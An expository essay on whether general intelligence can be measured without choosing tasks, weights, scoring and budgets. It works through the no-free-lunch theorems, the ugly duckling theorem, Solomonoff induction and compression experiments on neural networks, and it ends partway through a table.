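# Whether general intelligence can be defined without a frame of reference

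## What has to be specified before anything can be called generally intelligent

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different tasks rather than only one. Psychologists apply the phrase to people. Computer scientists use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean a machine of comparable breadth, though they disagree about how much breadth is enough. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of a machine without general intelligence. Legg and Hutter note in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if someone had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it.

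Breadth is much harder to define than skill at chess, where the rules determine who wins. To define breadth, someone has to specify which tasks count and how much each one matters, and a candidate that looks broad on one list of tasks may look narrow on another. It is unclear whether anyone can avoid that choice, for example by counting every possible task. Even if no one can, the choice does not obviously have to favour the things humans are good at.

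Here, a task is a situation together with a way of scoring what someone or something does in it. A learner is any procedure, living or artificial, that turns experience into predictions or actions, such as a child or a program that improves at chess by playing.

### Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8

Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give another rule that fits the same four numbers: 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position in the sequence. Under this rule, the fifth number is 58.

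The polynomial can be written as 2k + 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), where the long product is zero at each of the first four positions. Replacing the 2 in front of that product with another number c therefore leaves the first four numbers unchanged and makes the fifth 10 + 24c, so a suitable c will produce any fifth number, not just 58. A longer run of data does not help, because a product with more factors can be zero at every position in the run.

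So a learner that answers 10 is relying on something besides the data. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of its data to others that fit equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples seen. The term is not a criticism, since a learner with no bias would have no reason to prefer 10 to 58 or minus 3 and so could not answer.

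The bias in the puzzle is a preference for the simplest rule, known as Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter observe that intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so the people who write the tests reward this preference. But following the simplest rule can also lead to a bad result. In another of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Answering "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but at the thirteenth the stranger shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent person who had missed the pattern might say "No" and survive. A single task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, and a fair judgement has to draw on many.

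### Simplicity as the length of a program

"Simplest" needs a definition, and the usual one comes from the theory of computation. Something is computable if a computer program can work it out, given enough time and memory. The even numbers and the digits of pi are computable. Some things are not computable, such as the answer to the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This problem is called undecidable because no program can answer it correctly in every case.

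A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, such as a laptop with endless memory. There are infinitely many, each with its own programming language, and any of them can imitate any other using a translating program.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. Legg and Hutter compare a string of a trillion zeros with a long irregular string that starts 111010110000010. A short program can produce the first string by printing 0 a trillion times. The irregular string, if it has no pattern, needs a program about as long as itself, because the program more or less has to contain the string. Nearly all strings lack a pattern in this sense. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs with fewer than n digits, and the same counting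 shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which of the shorter candidates ever stop. It also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines adds at most the length of the translating program, a fixed amount that hardly matters for a trillion digits but can exceed the difference in length between two short rules. In an ordinary programming language, "double the position" is shorter than a polynomial with five coefficients. But an engineer could design a machine with that polynomial as a single built-in instruction, and on that machine the program that gives 58 might be the shorter one.

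### Four choices behind any overall score

Anyone who sets a school exam picks the questions, decides how many marks each carries, writes a marking scheme, and rules on the time limit and whether pupils may use calculators. A measure of intelligence needs the same four decisions. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds them into a formal definition: the statement that a learner is an AGI has no truth value until someone supplies a family of tasks, a distribution of weight over them, a measure of performance and a budget. The budget covers computation, memory, number of examples, elapsed time and use of outside tools. The simplest overall score is then a weighted average,

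G = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

where each s is the learner's score on one task within the budget, each w is that task's weight, and the weights add up to one.

Together the four choices make up a frame of reference. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses that phrase more narrowly, for a function that assigns a value to each level of skill at each task. Changing only the weights can reverse a ranking. For example, one learner might score 0.9 on number puzzles and 0.3 on finding its way round an unfamiliar town, while another scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights the first learner ranks higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but if finding the way gets three quarters of the weight, the second ranks higher, 0.5 to 0.45.

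Majumdar proves that the same learner can count as an AGI under one set of task weights and fail under another. The proof is simple: it puts all the weight on a task the learner does well, then all of it on a task the learner does badly. This shows that weights are indispensable, but it leaves open whether any two *reasonable* sets of weights would disagree. AQualifying second result concerns small changes to the weights. If a standard allows failure on 5% of the weighted tasks, and the learner fails even one task, then moving slightly more than 5% of the weight onto that task makes the learner fail the standard. Majumdar describes such shifts as arbitrarily small, but the proof does not support that, because the shift has to exceed the allowed failure rate. A learner with a comfortable margin would still pass after a smaller shift.

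One way to avoid weighting tasks is to judge each learner by its worst result. Majumdar objects that adding a single task chosen to make a learner fail then drags the whole score down, so the choice of tasks matters more than before. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) raise a different problem, that two systems can have the same average although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose plotting success against difficulty and looking at the shape of the curve. This improves on a bare average, but their further claim that it makes the result independent of the particular sample of tasks seems overstated. Each point on the curve is still a weighted average over the tasks at that level of difficulty, and someone has to supply the scale of difficulty as well.

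A frame of reference has to specify how scoring treats time. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round and sticks to it. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 points a round, then finds a way to earn a full point every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads with about 90 points to 36. The second draws level at round 640, and by round 1,000 it leads with 936 points to about 900. Which agent did better depends on when the examiner stops counting, or on how much less a late point is worth than an early one.

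Researchers disagree about whether to specify resources. Legg and Hutter call limits on computation "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would rate it above a human because its brain is smaller. Majumdar replies in effect that a claim of generality that ignores the computing budget will change its truth value as computers grow more powerful. Chollet is concerned with a different resource, experience. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years of play behind it when it beat top human players, and it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its being opened to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet concludes that unlimited practice, or unlimited knowledge supplied by the programmers,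 can produce skill without the ability to adapt. The rat example is a good argument against marking a learner down for its hardware, but the fourth choice still has to be made, since "no limit" is also a setting and favours learners able to use endless resources.

### Three meanings of "general"

Much of the quarrelling over general intelligence comes from different ideas of its scope, meaning the set of tasks over which someone claims generality.

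In its strongest sense, "general" means good at every possible task. Majumdar points out that nothing computable can meet this standard, because a task can contain the halting problem. Excluding the unsolvable tasks saves the definition, but its meaning then depends mostly on that exclusion. A weaker definition requires only a good average over all possible problems, but the no-free-lunch theorems prove that all learners do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. Chollet distinguishes "any task at all" from any task that a learner could practically tackle in our universe, whose physical laws make it rather special. The second set is far smaller, and the theorems do not directly apply to it.

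Others use "generally intelligent" to mean good at the range of things humans do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems, reproduces a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel on which a "fully general" system can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. Majumdar asks which humans, with what schooling and what tools, and adds that people fail at large-scale arithmetic that machines do easily. The question about which humans is fair, but an examiner can answer it by naming a reference group and a list of tasks. The point about arithmetic is not an objection to this definition, which covers only what humans can do.

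General intelligence can also mean the ability to learn anything, given enough time, memory and data, rather than present ability. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines it this way, as the capacity to acquire competence in any domain "given sufficient time and information". By this measure, a young child who can do far less than an adult today may not be behind at all, because the child may be able to learn just as much. The problem is the word "sufficient". Legg and Hutter remark that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually succeed without much intelligence, so if time is unlimited, a blind search can qualify on any problem whose solutions it can recognise. If time is limited, what the learner can master depends on where someone sets the limit.

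### Three claims about frames

People who say that intelligence is "relative" or "human-centred" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The nine cases that follow test each claim.

The most modest claim is that a measure of general intelligence needs *some* frame. The four choices above strongly support this claim, even for measures that aim to be universal. Legg and Hutter describe their measure as "in no way anthropocentric", meaning that it does not take its tasks or standards from humans. It is a serious attempt at a frame without humans, but it still specifies everything a frame contains: computable environments as the tasks, more weight for those with shorter programs, total reward as the score, and no limit on computation.

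A further claim is that humans must choose the frame. This is trivially true of any measure that humans publish. The more interesting version is that neither mathematics nor the physical world singles out one frame as correct, so somebody's preference has to decide. Chollet takes this view of scope, calling the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". Even if that is right, a frame chosen by humans need not be based on humans. People chose both the foot, which was based on the human body, and the original metre, which was based on the size of the Earth.

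The boldest claim is that the frame must consist of tasks humans can do. Chollet defends a version of it, arguing that a human frame is both legitimate and necessary. The claim is appealing partly because there are so few other examples of general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* treats human intelligence as the only one available for study, and so tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans happen to have. Other researchers look for tasks elsewhere. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) mentions a proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues to measure skill acquisition without using human cognition as the reference point. Its own tests use small artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules. People wrote the rules, but the difficulty of a test depends on how many rules, and which ones, the experimenters hold back, rather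 than on human ability.

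## The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible problem counts equally, every learner gets the same average score as a tossed coin. Equal weighting would avoid the choice of tasks, but it therefore can't measure intelligence. Wolpert proved the first of the theorems in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), though Cullen Schaffer had already popularised the result in 1994 from a draft of the paper. Their versions concern classification, or assigning the right label to each case, and others cover prediction and search. All of them are mathematical results related to the philosopher David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that no amount of past regularity logically guarantees more of the same.

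### Three breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain the prediction version with bowls of oatmeal in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. Every morning the oatmeal is either tasty (T) or not (N), and before each breakfast a learner guesses which, knowing only how the earlier ones turned out. Over three days there are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A learner needs a guess for each of seven pasts: no breakfasts yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN. With two possible guesses for each past, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners.

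All 128 have the same record, with an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in another three, and 1 in the last. This includes some that look sensible, such as "repeat yesterday", and others that look perverse, such as "reverse yesterday". Both predict T on day one. After that, "repeat yesterday" predicts whatever happened the day before, and "reverse yesterday" predicts the opposite.

The proof is that, for any learner, each pattern of right and wrong guesses belongs to exactly one history. If the pattern is right, wrong, right, for example, the learner's guess for day one is fixed, so knowing it was right gives the first breakfast. That breakfast determines the guess for day two, and knowing that guess was wrong gives the second breakfast. The third follows in the same way. Of the eight patterns, one contains no wrong guesses, three contain one, three contain two, and one contains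 three. The same argument works for any number of days.

| History | Mistakes by "repeat yesterday" | Mistakes by "reverse yesterday" | Equal weights | Uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

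With equal weights, both learners make 12 mistakes in 24 guesses, an expected error of 1/2. The tie disappears if the two constant histories, TTT and NNN, get a weight of 1/4 each and the other six get 1/12 each. "Repeat yesterday" makes one mistake across the two constant histories and eleven across the other six, so its expected error is 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/12 × 11/3 = 7/18, or about 39%. "Reverse yesterday" makes five mistakes across the constant histories and seven across the others, so its expected error is 1/4 × 5/3 + 1/12 × 7/3 = 11/18, or about 61%.

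Only the weights have changed. Under the uneven weights, each breakfast has a two-in-three chance of matching the one before, which a learner can exploit. Under equal weights, that chance is one half, because TTT is as likely as TTN. If the extra weight goes to the alternating histories TNT and NTN instead, the two learners swap scores.

### Seen and unseen cases

In classification, a learner sees some cases with their correct labels and has to label the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the example of labelling bowls of oatmeal as tasty (T) or not (N). Temperature, colour and smell each have two options, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. Suppose the learner has seen the labels of six kinds. Four of the 256 labellings fit what it has seen, and they label the last two kinds TT, TN, NT and NN. Whatever the learner guesses for those two, one of the four labellings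 makes both guesses right, two make only one right, and one makes both wrong.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short general proof. Suppose there are k possible labels and every labelling of the cases has equal weight. Then, for any case the learner has not seen, each labelling that fits the examples and gives the case label A is matched by another that gives it label B and is otherwise identical. So each of the k labels is equally common for that case among the labellings that fit the examples. Any guess, however the learner chooses it, is therefore wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for two labels. The error rate stays the same when averaged over all unseen cases and all the examples the learner might have seen.

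The theorems assume that only unseen cases count and that all wrong answers are equally bad. Without the first condition, a learner that memorised its examples would beat one that forgot them. To see why the second matters, suppose the labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the right answer. If every labelling has equal weight, a learner that always guesses 5 has an average penalty of 10, while one that always guesses 0 has an average of 35. The way an examiner scores answers can therefore separate learners even when the weights do not. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), discusses differences between learners that do exist.

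### Searching for the best point

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search. Here the learner is looking for the best of a finite set of points, as an engineer might look for the wing shape with the least drag. It inspects one point at a time, sees that point's value, and uses everything it has seen to decide where to look next. It never inspects the same point twice. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, write the theorem as

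Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

where both sums run over every possible problem f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that searcher a finds in its first m inspections, and c turns such a list into a score, for example the lowest value found. The symbol δ stands for 1 when the score equals k and for 0 otherwise. Each side of the equation therefore counts the problems on which a searcher scores exactly k, and the two counts agree for every k and every pair of searchers.

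The theorem also follows from a counting argument. For any searcher and any list of m values, the searcher's first point is fixed, the first value on the list determines its second point, and so on. The list therefore fixes the problem's values at m points and leaves the other points free. If there are X points and Y possible values, exactly Y^(X−m) problems produce that list, and this number is the same for every searcher.

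Averaged over all problems, a method that always moves uphill is therefore no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill. Igel and Toussaint show that finding one of n good points among X points takes (X + 1)/(n + 1) inspections on average. For example, finding a prize hidden in one of 99 boxes takes an average of 50 openings, whatever the search method.

One searcher can still be preferable to another with the same average. Wolpert and Macready point out that one may beat another badly on a few problems and lose to it narrowly on many, which could be a reason for someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters to prefer the first. Their measure also ignores computing time, so two searchers that need the same number of inspections may take vastly different amounts of time to run.

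All searchers can tie even on a set that leaves out some possible problems. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that, within a set of equally weighted problems, all searchers tie exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a problem, it also contains every problem with the same values shuffled among the points. For example, if a prize may be in box A, B or C, the three possible problems form a closed set, and no order of opening the boxes has an advantage. If the prize can only be in A or B, the set lacks the problem with the prize in C, and a searcher that opens C last beats one that opens it first.

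Closed sets are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of problems with three points and two possible values are closed. With four points, 31 of 65,535 are closed, and with five, 63 of about 4.3 billion. The count alone does not prove much, because real problems are not drawn at random from a list of sets. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that in many real problems, points that lie close together have similar values. If the best and worst values never lie side by side in a set of problems, for example, the set is not closed, because some shuffle of the values would put them side by side. This guarantees only that some searcher will do better than another by some measure, and the difference may be slight. Igel and Toussaint call it a "free appetizer". Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, starts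 from the same condition to investigate when the equal average stops reflecting benchmark results.

Igel and Toussaint's main result is that, when problems have unequal weights, all searchers still tie if and only if any two problems with the same values in a different order have the same weight. The uneven breakfast weights meet this condition, since TTN, TNT and NTT each get 1/12, and so do TNN, NTN and NNT. Someone inspecting the three days to find a tasty breakfast therefore does equally well with any strategy, but someone predicting the breakfasts can do better with a good one. Finding one tasty breakfast raises the odds of another equally for both remaining days, which helps with predicting them but not with choosing which day to inspect next.

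### The ugly duckling theorem

Many learners rely on similarity, labelling a new case like the most similar case they have seen. But judging similarity also requires counting some properties more than others, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. Any two different things share the same number of possible properties, so if every property counts equally, all pairs are equally similar. Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

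Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* and discusses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a universe containing only three things. Suppose they are two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. Each property picks out the group of things that have it, so there is one property for each of the eight possible groups. Two groups contain both swans, {A, B} and {A, B, D}, and two contain both swan A and the duckling, {A, D} and {A, B, D}. In a larger universe, each property still either includes or excludes each thing, so any two things share exactly a quarter of all the properties.

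Blumson shows that it is hard to remove artificial properties, such as "is a swan or weighs under a gram", from the list. Removing the properties that nothing has leaves every pair exactly as similar as before. Keeping only the most specific properties makes every pair equally dissimilar, since no two different things share any. Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties but give more weight to the more natural or important ones.

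Those weights on features play the same role as an examiner's weights on tasks. Some philosophers think the world itself makes certain properties more natural than others, and David Lewis gave the mass and charge of particles as examples. If they are right, and if such naturalness also extends to birds and breakfasts, a measure of similarity could be correct independently of human interests. Watanabe's theorem proves that unequal weights are necessary, but it doesn't settle whether they come from the world or from human interests.

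### Whether equal weights are neutral

In 1996 Wolpert concluded from the theorems that all learners are equivalent on average under equal weights, which can look like a way of assuming nothing. His test case was cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. The researcher holds back part of the data, tries each method on it, and keeps the one that does best. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert showed that, with equal weights, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. He argued that nobody can justify preferring either procedure without some assumption about the problems they will face. He did not claim that the two work equally well in practice.

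Critics answered that equal weighting is itself a strong assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, which describes equal weighting as the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Equal weights over all possible sequences of colours imply that tomorrow it is just as likely to be green as blue. Someone who adopts these weights is therefore certain in advance that experience will be useless.

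Wolpert replied that other weightings exist, but as many favour one learner as favour its rival, so the equal weighting is the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that this only moves the same difficulty to the question of how to weight the weightings. Wolpert's average weights them all equally, which assumes the kind of equal weighting his critics had questioned. In the breakfast example, for every weighting that favours TTT there is one that favours TNT just as strongly, so averaging them equally brings each history back to 1/8.

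In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) warns against reading the theorems as advocating equal weights, which are a tool for proving other things. His central result is now that a learner's expected performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the weights of the problems it meets. This expected performance is the weighted average G, with every possible problem included as a task and the weights determined by the world. Wolpert adds that scientists argue endlessly about most assumptions, such as a preference for simple theories, but almost never about the one behind cross-validation, which no one has managed to write down.

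The later reading is much easier to defend. The theorems prove that if the weights are equal, all learners tie. To conclude that all learners are equally justified, Wolpert would also need a reason to think that equal weights describe the world or are the only reasonable starting point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert, not the people who use cross-validation, must provide that reason, and that he has not done so. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the real probability of a whole learning problem.

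### Learners that take a model as well as data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't require weighting the situations. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. For instance, "repeat yesterday" gets everything wrong in the history NTN, while a learner that starts with N and then predicts the opposite of the previous day gets everything right. So no learner that works from data alone is universal, in the sense of doing well wherever any learner could. Each has an inductive bias that will be wrong for some situations another learner could have handled. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proved a related limit for computable patterns in 1963.

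But many standard methods need a model as well as data, meaning a list of candidate rules that the user supplies. Empirical risk minimisation, one of the most common methods in machine learning, picks the rule on the list that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. If the list contains F rules and there are n examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln F / 2n). For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The opposite method picks the rule that makes the *most* mistakes, and by the same mathematics it ends up close to the worst rule on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that empirical risk minimisation is justified relative to its model and the opposite method is not. They give a similar argument for cross-validation.

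This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's and Schaffer's results. If all labellings of a very large number of cases have equal weight, then for nearly every labelling each rule on a short list is wrong about half the time. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because the best rule is almost as bad as the worst. It is useful only when the list contains a good rule, which depends on the world. The guarantee also assumes that the examples and the later cases come independently from the same source. Wolpert objects that researchers often present such guarantees as if they held for unseen cases with no assumption about the weights, and argues that this does not follow.

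Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that someone still has to justify the choice of model, and that this leads back to Hume's problem. But their account leaves less to justify. A doctor who predicts recoveries from age and blood pressure has to defend the claim that some simple rule based on those two quantities works tolerably well, but doesn't need a theory of how learnable the universe is. They admit that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, fits their account less well, because its method and model are hard to separate.

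### Claims about general intelligence

The theorems rule out one measure of general intelligence, which is performance across every possible problem, each with equal weight. On that measure, a child, Deep Blue and a coin all get the same score on cases they have not seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald remark that the theorems concern fully specified procedures and so do not cover informal human reasoning. That exemption seems too broad for a human taking this test. The classification proof requires only that all labels remain equally likely given everything the guesser knows, so it applies whether the guess comes from a formula or a hunch.

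Any useful measure must therefore weight problems unequally or leave some out. This strongly supports the modest claim that a measure of general intelligence needs a frame of reference, since it rules out equal weighting of all problems, the most obvious way to do without one. It doesn't support the claim that the frame must be human. Any weighting that breaks the symmetry, including Legg and Hutter's, can give learners different scores, and theirs is defined without reference to people.

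People often cite the theorems for conclusions they don't support. Lattimore and Hutter note that the theorems are often used to argue that there can be no general-purpose learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) lists works from 1999 to 2013 that use them to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method. A learner that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others, but those can be problems that nobody will ever face, and it may do only slightly worse on them. If a learner made no mistakes on one problem in a thousand, an average error of 50.05% on the other 999 would balance this. That thousandth could include every problem of interest to anyone, because the overwhelming majority of possible labellings have no pattern.

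In *No Free Lunch*, a recent introduction to the theorems for an anthology of classic papers in complexity science, Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest that many papers would never appear if authors had to explain how they violated the theorem's "iron-clad bounds". The complaint is fair when authors claim that their method is best on every possible problem. But most report that one method beat another on a particular collection of problems, which does not violate the bounds. The bounds apply to the average over all problems, or over a set closed under permutation, and a collection of photographs or medical records is very unlikely to be such a set.

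## A preference for simple patterns, tried on many kinds of data

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out equal weights for all problems, but they don't specify which unequal weights to use. A popular proposal is to give simpler problems more weight, whatever they are about. If one preference for simplicity works on photographs, speech and flight records, an examiner could weight tasks without relying on a list of things humans do.

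### Solomonoff induction

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published the purest version of this idea in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes a learner that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. It starts with every program for a universal Turing machine and gives a program that is L bits long a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. As each symbol arrives, the learner discards the programs that would have printed something else. It then adds up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next, does the same for those that print 1, and uses each total's share of the sum as the probability of that symbol.

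For example, suppose there are only three programs. "Print 0 forever" is 3 bits long, "print 01 over and over" is 5 bits, and "print 0101 and then 1 forever" is 8 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256. After seeing 0101, the learner can rule out the first program. The second program prints 0 next, and the third prints 1. The second has eight times the weight of the third, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 8/9.

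The weight 2^(−L) is the chance of producing a given L-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the same weights follow from treating all programs alike. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, 32,768 begin with a given 5-bit program but only 4,096 begin with a given 8-bit program, and the machine ignores whatever follows the program. Treating programs alike therefore gives some data more weight than other data. Treating every possibility alike is not a neutral rule, because someone first has to decide what the possibilities are.

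Solomonoff induction guarantees a limit on the learner's total error for any sequence that a program can print. The error on each prediction is the probability the learner gave to anything except the right symbol. If a program K bits long prints the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K, even if the sequence never ends.

The bound holds because the correct program never contradicts the data, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2^(−K). If p is the probability the learner gave to each symbol that occurred, the product of all the p's is therefore also at least 2^(−K). Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln p over all predictions is at most K ln 2. The error on each prediction is 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p, so the total error is also at most K ln 2.

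A learner that always predicts the symbol it considers likelier makes at most K wrong predictions, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the pattern. Each wrong prediction means that the learner gave the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least ln 2 to a total loss that cannot exceed K ln 2. If the pattern has a 100-bit program, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, even in an endless sequence.

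No computer can run the method exactly, because of the halting problem. The guarantee assumes that the data come from a computable process, and the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature may not be bound by statisticians' computational limits. The guarantee also leaves open when the errors will come. After an unbroken run of 1s, the learner assigns a slightly higher probability to an exception at symbol 1,000,000 than at symbol 982,093, because a shorter program can specify the rounder number. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers.

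Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, examines the preference for simplicity, which seems to contribute less than its supporters suppose. The proof requires only that the correct program has some weight w, and the errors then total at most ln(1/w). For example, a program that prints the digits of pi could be given half of all the weight, with the other half shared out as before. The limit on errors would fall to 0.69 for pi and rise by only 0.69 for every other sequence. Any weighting of an infinite list of programs must give most of them small weights, but the guarantee doesn't require the favoured programs to be short.

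### Lattimore and Hutter's free lunch

Unlike Solomonoff's learner, a learner doing classification doesn't find out after each prediction whether it was right. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some learners still do better than chance at classification if simpler labellings are given more weight, so learners no longer all perform equally well.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses the simplest labelling, in which every case has the label 1. The program for this labelling is so short that the labelling keeps a fixed share of the weight however many cases there are. Suppose the learner has seen all but a few labels, and every label it has seen is 1. A labelling with an exception among the last few cases has to specify where the exception is, which takes a longer program as the number of cases grows. The weight of such labellings therefore shrinks towards zero, so 1 is a better guess than 0. If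 the learner has seen any 0s, it can use a fixed answer that is wrong at most half the time. Its average error is therefore below one half. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

They also prove a more useful limit on the error rate of a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. When the examples are a small random fraction of the cases, the error rate is at most roughly twice the complexity of the true labelling divided by the number of examples. With a million cases, 100,000 random examples and a true labelling that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 2%.

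The examples do need to be varied. Suppose there are 16 cases, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label for each is its first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight cases, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule that fits them is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight.

This bias excludes no computable pattern, and the error rate of Lattimore and Hutter's learner falls towards zero on any labelling whose complexity grows more slowly than the number of cases. They also make a stronger claim, that the bias is universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another. This is wrong as stated, because a problem whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight, and both may be highly structured.

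The preference for simple patterns also differs from human bias. The digits of pi look random to a person, but a very short program can generate them. A friend's face is easy for a person to recognise but hard to describe in code. Simplicity weighting could therefore provide a frame of reference that is not centred on humans, though it still depends on the reference machine.

### Compressing real data

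Whether the bias is useful depends on the data learners actually meet. Goldblum and colleagues investigated this in 2023 with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary compression program. After they shuffled the data, the same program needed 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from patterns in the original order.

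Compression can also measure how well a network predicts labels. The CIFAR-10 collection contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and a plain list of their labels takes about 3.3 bits per photograph. If a network gives the right label a probability of 1/2, one bit is enough to specify that label to someone who has the network. Goldblum and colleagues added these bits to the size of the compressed network and about 2.5 kilobytes of code. The total was far smaller than the plain list for CIFAR-10 and for most of the tables of data they tried.

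Their own no-free-lunch theorem uses the same argument in reverse. Random labels are almost certainly incompressible, so no short program can predict them much better than chance, because a program that did would compress them. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe must still leave about 0.99 bits of uncertainty per label, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. This theorem covers labels the classifier has already seen, whereas Wolpert's concerns unseen cases. A classifier can fit random labels only if it is large enough to memorise them.

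In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues trained convolutional image networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, on data that were not images. They took tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays and turned each feature into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation to each other, yet the networks predicted new cases well.

The researchers also used the length of the compressed network to calculate an upper limit on its error. For instance, if a network compresses to 2,000 bits and has 50,000 examples, its error rate on new cases will almost certainly be at most about 12 percentage points higher than on its examples. These limits came close to the actual error rates. This is good evidence that a bias designed for pictures is useful elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the bias is the best one for tables.

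The remaining experiments used language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions did so more strongly. But GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which could explain the preference. The researchers therefore also tested versions of the older GPT-2 with random weights and no training. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits from each model and estimated their average complexity:

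| Source of the sequences | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

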